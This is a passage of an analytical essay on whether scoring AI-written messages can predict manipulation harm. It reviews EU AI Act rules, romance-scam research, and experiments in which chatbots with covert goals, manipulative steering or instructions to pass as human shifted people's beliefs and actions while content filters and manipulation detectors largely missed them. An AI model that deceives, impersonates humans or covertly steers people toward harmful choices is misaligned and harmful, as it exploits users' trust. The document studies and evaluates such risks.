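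Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson raised a different problem in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999). The usual experiments present short, simple information about the source first and longer arguments later. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the source information long and complicated, it was the involved participants who responded to it. They concluded that people use a single process, working through whatever evidence they have the energy for. This counts against the two-route theory but does little to support message scores, since a message's effect would still depend on how much effort its reader was making.

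The model is also hard to refute because Petty and Cacioppo allow the same feature to play several roles. For example, a beautiful face may be only a cue in a bank advert but a relevant argument in a shampoo advert. With enough of this freedom, researchers can make almost any result fit the model afterwards.

The replication record is mixed too. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), run at twenty university sites and online, retested a related prediction that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Strong arguments did better overall, but there was no sign that they had a larger advantage among those people. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu (2017) then recovered the effect with procedures they considered more faithful to the theory. The original finding may be real but fragile, so an evaluator can't rely on it much to predict what will happen outside the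 laboratory.

Even if Petty and Cacioppo's model is broadly right, it fits distracted people better than desperate ones. Someone who is falling in love with a stranger online may think about the stranger's messages all day. They are very motivated to think, but they badly want to reach a particular conclusion. The model allows for this kind of biased thinking, though Petty and Cacioppo's classic experiments don't show how strong it is. Experiments on emotional arousal bear on that more directly.

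### What EU law requires

Article 5(1)(a), one of two bans in the EU's AI Act that bear on manipulation, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), all these conditions must hold together, with a plausible causal link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

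A scorer with only the text could start by looking for deceptive techniques. The phrase "otherwise wouldn't have" is harder to assess because it requires a comparison with what people do without the system's influence. That comparison measures efficacy, which a judge's rating of a message doesn't. The guidelines also describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors. One example is a system that uses an individual's personal data to write highly persuasive messages. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data.

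Article 5(1)(b) focuses more on the recipient. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they materially distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of systems that target older people with deceptive offers and scams. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, cites an example from the Commission's guidelines in which an algorithm directs adverts for predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes. The choice of audience makes this conduct exploitative, even though the advert's wording could be the same everywhere.

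The list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act doesn't include grief, loneliness or infatuation, but the Future of Privacy Forum explains that exploiting vulnerabilities outside the list can still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Regulators would therefore probably judge a system that targeted lonely forty-year-olds under Article 5(1)(a) and one that targeted confused eighty-year-olds under Article 5(1)(b).

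Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. An incitement to suicide is clearly dangerous from its wording, but in most other cases the wording reveals little about these factors. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that the "average consumer", a standard benchmark in EU consumer law, may not be much help when a system writes highly personalised messages to manipulate one individual, and the average reader on a panel has the same weakness.

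Article 5 offers only limited support for this kind of measurement. It regulates what people sell and do, and doesn't tell developers how to test a model before release. In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission advises regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The law doesn't cover emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. In another post in its series, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect.

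A low message score can't by itself establish that a system is lawful. A provider has some defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. To know which precautions are appropriate, it would need at least a rough idea of who is likely to be hurt.

### How romance scammers choose their victims

If recipients matter as much as this view supposes, people who manipulate for a living should spend time choosing them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they do. The paper covers romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months and then steers the victim into fake cryptocurrency investments. Criminal syndicates run much of it from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers.

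Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to pass the case to senior staff, who took the money.

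Workers screen people early and keep screening them because building trust takes so much labour. They infer how much money a person has from their job, lifestyle and assets, and look for signs of susceptibility, such as loneliness, eagerness for connection, prompt replies and a lack of scepticism. They drop people who have little money, rarely answer, keep expressing doubts or never warm to them. One trafficking survivor described collecting personal details in the first few conversations so that the team could decide whether to continue.

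The operators look for people who have a lot to lose and are likely to yield, then write to them every day for weeks. In doing so, they deliberately produce the covariance between weight and yielding that a panel average leaves out. A representative panel would give a very low score to an opening message that almost everyone ignores, but the message could still succeed by finding the few who answer.

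I would be wrong to treat this as a measurement, though, and so would anyone else.

The interviews are qualitative and don't show how many people the workers drop, or how much more likely the remaining ones are to pay. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample isn't random. A syndicate could also believe in a screening method that does very little. Still, the syndicates have strict quotas and a strong interest in not wasting labour, so their belief that the choice of person matters is some evidence that it does.

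Language models already help write scam messages. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly for polishing drafts, translating, and composing replies from the chat history. None described a fully automated scam, partly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. In these operations, the model supplies fluent text while people choose the targets. A test of the model's prose would cover its direct contribution fairly well but miss most of what makes that contribution dangerous. Translation adds to the problem because it lets workers approach people whose language they don't speak.

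Gressel and colleagues also tested whether automatic filters could recognise the fraud from its text. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days and ending before any request for money. Three experts checked 40% of them for realism. The researchers then ran every message through three commercial filters, and counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any of its messages. They did the same with other scams and with ordinary chats.

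| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline result is that the filters detected 0.0% of romance-baiting dialogues. The filters flagged some, as the table shows, but the researchers inspected the flags and judged every one a false positive. In one case, OpenAI's filter had mislabeled affectionate teasing as harassment.

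OpenAI and Google built their filters mainly to catch toxic language, and those filters missed the tax scams too, so their failure here is weak evidence against scoring messages. Llama Guard is the fairer test, and its drop from 97.6% to 2.0% suggests that friendly messages contain very little that a filter can detect when it reads them one at a time. But a judge who read all seven days together might notice intimacy growing suspiciously fast, and Gressel and colleagues recommend building detectors that do this. The experiment therefore counts against scoring single messages, but it doesn't show that a scorer of whole conversations would need to know anything more about the recipient.

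In a week-long experiment, researchers enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, and 22 finished. The researchers told them that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners. One partner was a person and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with instructions to pass as human. The volunteers didn't know this. Both partners kept things platonic and followed a seven-day plan for building trust. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

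With the AI, 46% of volunteers complied, compared with 18% with the human partners. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007). The differences were clear in emotional trust and felt connection, and weaker in reliability. Volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

With 22 people, those percentages amount to ten who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but that depends on how many of the four also complied with the AI. The usual test for paired yes-or-no answers, McNemar's exact test, counts only people who complied with one partner but not the other. If all four also complied with the AI, the p-value is about 0.03. If one of them refused the AI, it rises to 0.07, and if all four did, to 0.18.

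The comparison was also imperfect. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different pretext, and some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, work under threat of violence, so they might well have closed some of the gap. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and argue that their volunteers were probably harder to fool than typical victims because they were more used to digital technology. That may be true, but the volunteers were instructed to keep chatting every day, which removed the easiest defence, to stop replying.

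For questions about recipients and timing, the study's design matters more than its sample size. Every volunteer talked to both partners, so differences between volunteers can't explain why the AI did better. If the result holds up, it is evidence that the persuader matters, as defenders of message scores have argued. The researchers had to screen out anyone in severe distress, which excluded some of the people a scammer might most want to find. They also didn't ask a comparison group to install the app on the first day, so we can't tell how much of the 46% was due to the preceding week of friendship.

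## Whether scores for messages predict what people believe and do

If message scores are a good guide to harm, the messages and models that score highest should also change people the most, and several research groups have tested whether they do. A judge's rating is a guide to Y, the chance that a person yields, only if it predicts how far readers' beliefs will move and that movement predicts what they will do. A tester who counts manipulative phrases also assumes that those phrases make a message effective.

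### From ratings to belief change

It can take months to find out whether an advert makes people stop smoking, so health campaigners show several drafts to a small audience and ask how convincing each one seems. Communication researchers call these ratings perceived effectiveness, as distinct from actual effectiveness, which is the change in attitudes, intentions or behaviour. OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, in which judges rate arguments for persuasiveness, measures perceived effectiveness.

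In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), James Dillard and two co-authors pooled 40 estimates of this relationship. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes, which they took as support for testing messages by asking people's opinions of them.

In *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019), Daniel O'Keefe argues that such correlations "do not – and cannot" show that ratings rank messages correctly. The correlations compare individuals, but a campaigner choosing between drafts needs to compare messages.

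Ratings can correlate strongly with belief change across readers and still fail to identify the more persuasive message. In an invented example, four people read message A, rate it 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and move 1, 3, 5 and 7 points towards its position. Four others read message B, rate it 2, 4, 6 and 8, and move 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. Across the eight readers, ratings and movement correlate at 0.90, more than twice the figure from the 2007 review. But B has the larger average effect (5 points against 4) despite its lower average rating (5 against 6). The correlation is high only because some readers are easier to please than others, and they both give higher ratings and move further.

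O'Keefe is right that a strong correlation across individuals can't establish that ratings rank messages correctly. But this doesn't show that ratings usually get the order wrong, and by the same logic, a weak correlation can't establish that they rank messages badly.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of ratings on chatbot conversations. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In most conditions the researchers gave the model a hidden aim. Some aims were harmful, such as pushing paid products or encouraging people to rely on the AI for company, and others were benign, such as pointing out cheaper options. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after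 the conversation.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts that other teams had written to detect manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion. Nearly all of these scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed, with correlations between about −0.05 and 0.04. A general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5 had the strongest correlation, 0.137, which accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in belief change.

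These results are poor, but the test was hard. It measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so someone who moved 20 points away from the model's advice counted the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. With direction included, the best correlation fell to 0.095. Every participant also talked to the same model, so the study tested whether scores predict which conversations move people most. It did not test whether they predict which of two models moves people more, which is what a company comparing models needs to know.

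Shen and colleagues also had four language models read each transcript, along with the statement and the participant's starting rating, and predict the final rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than for any of the detectors. Some of that may come from the starting rating, since a person who begins at 95 can hardly go up. The transcripts also include everything the participant typed, so these forecasts don't score the message alone.

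Adding the participant's demographic details and personality scores didn't help much, however. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 0.384 to 0.424. This is weak evidence against measuring the recipient, at least with a questionnaire about fixed traits.

The forecasts were also imprecise. Actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everybody would have given a root-mean-square error of about 22. GPT-4o's was 20. According to the paper's abstract, the models systematically underestimate how far people move, but the detailed results are more mixed. The average change was 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B 6.1. A tester couldn't apply the same correction to every model, because some forecasts were too low and others too high.

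### From manipulative wording to effect

The Google DeepMind experiments that King summarised test the link between manipulative wording and its effects more directly, because the researchers varied how manipulative the model was. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in total, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

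Participants were randomly assigned to three groups, two of which talked to a model with a covert goal. The researchers steered one version towards particular manipulative techniques and told the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group turned over cards containing short arguments, analysts' opinions or customer reviews, which were also one-sided. Comparisons with this group therefore show how much more effect a conversation has than reading one-sided text, and they understate its effect compared with no persuasion at all.

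In the policy experiments, participants discussed questions such as whether Britain should end tax breaks for private schools. Afterwards they could sign a petition and give part of a £3 bonus to a made-up campaign group. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real £1 on their choice and whether to ask for a meeting with an adviser. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial or ask to consult a health adviser.

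The researchers counted a belief as "strengthened" if the person started out neutral or on the model's side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. They counted it as "flipped" if the person started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

The researchers used a language model to check replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, false promises and blaming an out-group. They applied this judge only to the policy conversations because they had checked its accuracy only there. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of the tested model's replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% without it.

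Steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies. It had a much smaller effect on people, as shown by these percentages, which are calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56.2% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49.3% | 45.7% | 31.5% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40.3% | 38.8% | 33.6% |
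| Policy: donated | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49.1% | 41.7% | 16.8% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65.1% | 62.3% | 35.2% |
| Finance: asked for advice | 19.7% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55.1% | 40.7% | 46.3% |
| Health: asked for advice | 21.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
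| Health: paid for trial | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

The steered and unsteered models differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes. None of the three was in public policy, the only area where anyone had counted the cues. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't consistently predict how well it succeeds.

I think that is fair as far as it goes, but the table also fits a milder reading.

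The steered model did better on all twelve outcomes, though its lead on policy donations was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The outcomes aren't independent, because the same participants contributed to several of them. Still, the steered model would be unlikely to lead on all twelve if steering had no effect. For flipped beliefs on policy, the gap was just under 4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 10. An effect of that size could matter a lot in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

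The researchers also checked whether particular cues were associated with success. Beliefs changed less in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned an out-group or raised doubts about the people and institutions around the participant. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These results don't show that guilt backfires, because the researchers didn't assign cues at random. A model may well appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain the smaller change in belief.

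A more basic problem is that the counts contain a lot of error. The judge agreed with expert labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the harder cases agreed with the judge barely more than chance would predict (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and with lay raters no more than chance would predict (−0.046). A count with this much error will correlate weakly with almost anything, which may partly explain the disappointing results.

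Simulated conversations gave higher rates. When a language model played the participant, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies with explicit steering, 22.3% with a covert goal only, and 1.9% when the model was just helping the simulated person decide. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increase to differences between how real and simulated people behave in conversation. They could also prompt the model more aggressively when no human would read the result, which may explain part of the increase. The ratio between the two steering conditions was about three to one in both settings. The simulation would therefore have given the right answer about how the two sets of instructions compared, but it would have overestimated how often customers would meet manipulation by a factor of more than two.

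### Subjects and countries

Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. With explicit steering, the odds of strengthening a belief were 4.76 times those for the cards in finance and 1.04 times in health. Without explicit steering, the model did worse than the cards in health.

But most of this contrast comes from the cards, which strengthened 58% of beliefs in health and 17% in finance. The share of people whose beliefs strengthened after talking to the steered model was highest in health and lowest in finance, the reverse of the order of the odds ratios. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually convincing. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other subjects. The study had no group that received no persuasion,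 so it's hard to say how much the cards and the chatbot each contributed to the contrast.

In the experiments, all twelve outcomes differed between countries. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to make commitments and spend money in the policy and health experiments, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

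These comparisons pooled all three groups, including the people who only saw cards. They show that people in different countries changed their minds at different rates during the study, but not that the AI had a larger effect in one country than another. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between countries. Even so, a company that tested only Americans would have little idea what results to expect in India.

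### A hidden aim without the tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, got a similar result by a different method. They gave 233 people hypothetical choices about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant, a second had one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had one with the same hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

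Adding the tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. In emotional decisions, they switched in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had only the hidden aim and 41.5% when it also had the tactics, compared with 12.8% with the neutral assistant. In financial decisions, the rates were 61.4% with the hidden aim alone and 59.6% with the tactics as well. The paper gives two rates for the neutral assistant in financial decisions, 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract, but the gap is large with either figure.

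The tactics did make people more suspicious. In their comments on the financial conversations, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant used tactics, compared with 13% when it had only the hidden aim.

With fewer than 40 people in each group and three decisions each, the study could not have detected a modest benefit from the tactics. The true difference could be 10 points or more in either direction. The study also excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress. But the effect of the hidden aim is too large to be noise, and it is a serious problem for anyone who scores text by looking for tactics, because a friendly, well-organised recommendation of a bad product contains no guilt trip. A judge who knew which product was best, or who had seen the operator's instructions to the model, would be much more likely to recognise the manipulation.

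Cue counts are still useful for some purposes. Akbulut and colleagues, like El-Sayed and colleagues before them, regard an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm whether or not it succeeds, and anyone who agrees has a reason to count attempts. But it is a mistake to treat a low count as evidence that the model has little effect on people.

### From belief to action

Most persuasion experiments in this field measure only opinions, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people to sign real petitions. In two studies with 14,779 UK adults, participants talked with a leading model about one of several causes, including nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only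 if they opened the petition, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form.

The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more likely to direct a donation to the organisation behind the petition.

The researchers then asked whether the approaches that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first study had 15 conditions (five models, each with three sets of instructions), and the correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signatures was 0.05. The second study had eight conditions, one for each persuasive strategy, and the correlation was 0.18.

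These correlations are much less precise than the number of participants might suggest, because each condition supplies only one data point. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so neither rules out a fairly strong relationship.

The instruction to provide facts and evidence about the issue had changed opinions most in the 2025 experiments, and it was again among the best at increasing support for the petition. But it was the worst of the eight strategies at getting people to sign, with a gain of 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, leading them through a series of small commitments gained 20.6, and a combined strategy that let the model choose freely among all the techniques gained 23.7.

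Conditions in which participants reported learning more also had larger effects on support for the petition, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. The correlations for effects on signing it were −0.15 and −0.16.

Information raised petition signing by 16.2 points, a big effect for a short conversation, and the other seven strategies also worked. The strategies differed much less in their effects on signing than in their effects on opinion. Their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were too small to distinguish from zero. A tester who measured only attitudes would have called the strategy with the smallest effect on them harmless, yet it raised signing by at least 16 points.

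Part of the explanation may be that attitude change and petition signing involve different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. They checked whether this pattern arose only because supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale, and concluded that it didn't. Existing supporters needed little further evidence but hadn't acted yet. An attitude score mostly registers change among the unconvinced, so it will tend to miss the effect on supporters.

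The Google DeepMind experiments show a similar gap between attitudes and behavior. In finance, the steered model strengthened nearly three times as many beliefs as the cards did, but the share of people asking to see an adviser rose only from 17% to 20%, which could be due to chance. The share who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 62%. Judging by attitudes alone would have overstated the effect on behavior here, and understated it for some strategies in the petition experiments.

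Signing a petition takes almost no effort or money, and the participants were paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Nobody knows whether opinions predict demanding actions better or worse than easy ones. Someone could agree entirely that an investment is sound and still not transfer their pension.

### From one task to another

A score on one task also has to apply to other tasks. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested this with six leading models. The models bargained over tokens, contributed to a village fund, argued the false side of a debate, answered a buyer's questions about a product and rated candidates on a committee. As a check, the researchers later added a sixth task, sorting someone's email under secret instructions to bury certain messages. They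 ran 13,590 scenarios in total.

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much each manipulated when its instructions allowed it, and compared the rankings for the first five tasks. The average rank correlation across the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055. The correlations ranged from 0.52 for bargaining and the village fund to −0.60 for the village fund and the debate, and four were negative. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sales task.

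With only six models, chance can easily change the rankings. The correlation between two rankings would have to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, and no pair comes close. By a rough calculation, five unrelated rankings would usually have an average correlation between −0.3 and 0.3. The data are therefore what you'd expect if models had no general tendency to manipulate, but a weak tendency could easily go undetected.

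The tasks don't measure the same thing, either. In the sales task, the score is the share of false or misleading answers. In the debate, it depends on whether the model succeeds in shifting a jury's beliefs. In the village, it is the share of tokens the model keeps for itself, which is selfish but not obviously manipulative. A model that is stingy, honest and good at debating would rank differently in each task without being meaningfully inconsistent. The targets were also other AI agents or a scripted buyer, so the study doesn't directly measure effects on people.

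Its other main finding was that manipulation in bargaining and the village fund, where a model can mislead others about what it will do, depended mostly on what the instructions permitted and whether lying carried a real penalty. In the tasks that relied on factual claims, it depended mostly on how badly the truth would hurt the model's case. A sales test built around a good product would therefore make most models look honest, because the truth would do little harm to their case.

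### What the defender can reply

Defenders of message scores can cite broad evidence about actions. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), O'Keefe, who also criticised the use of perceived effectiveness, compared effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation. He found that the variations' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" across the three outcomes. This evidence is far broader than the 23 conditions in two petition studies. If messages that work better on attitudes generally also work better on behaviour, the petition result may be an exception, perhaps one that applies when most of the people who act already agree.

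I'd give O'Keefe's review more weight for persuasive messages in general and the petition experiments more weight for chatbots. Unlike an advert, a chatbot can talk a willing person through signing.

A defender of message scores can also accept the petition result and measure a different outcome. A message score can be based on behavior instead of opinions, such as the average increase in signatures on a panel or the average amount that people donate or stake. These experiments therefore give testers a reason to measure what people do, but not yet a reason to measure who the people are or when the message reaches them.

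A score only has to rank models correctly to be useful for comparing a new model with an old one. The studies of GPT-4o and Gemini each used a single model as the persuader, so neither directly tests whether scores do this. Chen and colleagues compared models and found that the models' ranking mostly stayed the same across political issues.

We can partly check this with the Google DeepMind data if we treat the steered and unsteered versions of Gemini as two models. The order holds up well, since the steered version is ahead on every outcome. But the defence also needs a constant multiplier, *k*, to scale up an old estimate of harm, and the multiplier differed between domains. Steering increased the share of flipped beliefs by about a third in health, from 41% to 55%, but by less than a tenth in policy and finance. A company that measured *k* in finance and applied it to health would have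 badly underestimated the change.

Comparisons between models are safest when the differences in score are very large, as they were between Gemini 3 Pro and its rivals when Kowal and colleagues tested them on plainly harmful topics. No plausible scoring error could reverse that order. But their work also shows why a low score on one task shouldn't be assumed to hold for a similar one. Leading models refused virtually every direct request for help with a crime, yet many of the models tested in 2025 readily complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit it.

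## Whether fitting a message to its recipient makes it more persuasive

A persuader who knows something about a person can use that to rewrite the message to suit them (tailoring) or to decide whether to approach them (selection). In the expression for expected harm, tailoring changes Y, the chance that the person yields, and selection changes R, the chance that the message reaches them.

Experiments on microtargeting, the political and commercial name for tailoring, normally measure only the effect of changing the message. Researchers recruit a group of people, randomly assign each person a tailored message or a different one, and compare the averages. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it also prevents anyone from selecting the people who are easiest to persuade. If such an experiment finds no effect, tailoring the message to each reader probably adds little, but persuasion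 could still depend heavily on who the reader is.

### Adverts matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for tailoring outside the laboratory. The researchers ran three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, but they could target people who had "liked" particular pages. The researchers used a database of users' likes and personality questionnaire answers to find likes typical of extraverts or introverts. Liking *Stargate*, for instance, suggested introversion.

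The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to extraverted and introverted women, using some adverts written for extraverts and others for introverts. The adverts reached just over 3.1 million women, who made 390 purchases. The odds of buying were 1.54 times as high when the advert matched the woman's personality.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app and matched adverts to openness to experience, meaning a preference for novelty over convention. Matching raised the odds of installing the app by 31%, but the gain came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the mismatched advert, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the third campaign, the researchers wrote a calmer advert for a puzzle game whose audience leaned introverted, which raised the odds of installing by 15% over the company's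 usual advert.

In a 2018 letter, *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the women who saw a matched advert may already have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's delivery system selects who within that audience sees each advert, favouring people it predicts will respond. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results.

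The published counts leave some doubt about whether matching made the adverts more persuasive. In the beauty campaign, matching had no effect on clicks. Of the women who clicked on a matched advert, 4.6% bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one, so the whole gain arose after the click, on the shop's website. A well-matched advert might attract more serious buyers, but Facebook might also have shown it to different women. In the crossword campaign, the matched advert reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched advert only 8,926. Either uneven budgets or the delivery system might explain that gap.

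Gordon later helped to measure how common the problem is. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared one campaign with another on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's owner. Several of the researchers work for Meta, which gave them access to 86 characteristics of the people who saw each advert. If the audiences had differed only by chance, about 5% of the comparisons would have been statistically significant, but 25% were, and 22% of the differences were larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. Tests that kept a control group from seeing the advert showed no such imbalance.

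Burtch and colleagues don't consider this a fault in Meta's tests, because an advertiser usually wants to know how an advert will do with whatever audience the system finds for it. They show that advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving both adverts identical settings, though they found only 20 tests with fully identical settings.

Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, separated the effect of an advert's wording from that of the delivery system by adding a third version to a test on Meta. Its viewers saw the original advert, but the delivery system received the background information from a version aimed at women. When the advertiser bid high, that information alone raised women's share of the audience by 2.07 percentage points. Also showing people the women-targeted wording lowered it by 0.68 points. An ordinary test would have measured only the combined rise of 1.39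 points, without separating the two effects. The experiment covers a single campaign and measures who saw the advert, not whom it persuaded.

This confound weakens the 2017 study as evidence that tailored wording persuades people. It is also a problem for message scores, because on a platform like this it is hard to change a message without changing who sees it. A panel test holds the audience fixed, so it misses any effect the wording has on who sees the message.

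### Political messages and GPT-4

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide who reads what. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) used data on how different kinds of people had responded to a set of existing messages to predict the best one for each new person. On average, this beat other strategies by 70% or more. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they tested, and matching on several traits worked no better than matching on one.

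Sandra Matz returned to the subject with adverts written by ChatGPT in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). The paper covers four studies with 1,788 participants, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). In one part, people judged iPhone adverts written for different personalities. With each standard deviation increase in extraversion, people were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverts' advert. The equivalent increase for openness was $19, which could have been due to chance.

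Nobody in that study bought a phone. Much of the evidence for tailoring likewise consists of what people say about an advert, not what they do. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), for example, builds on a finding that people judge political adverts more persuasive when the adverts match their openness. But people's impressions can change without a matching change in their actions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations didn't consistently change with them.

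Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report the most direct test of tailoring by a language model in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They recruited 8,587 people in the US through Prolific and asked each for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. For some participants, it used between one and nine of these facts and was told not to mention them openly. For others, it used false facts. A third group read the most persuasive message it could write for a general audience, and a control group read nothing.

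| Issue | Tailored (points) | Generic (points) | Falsely tailored (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
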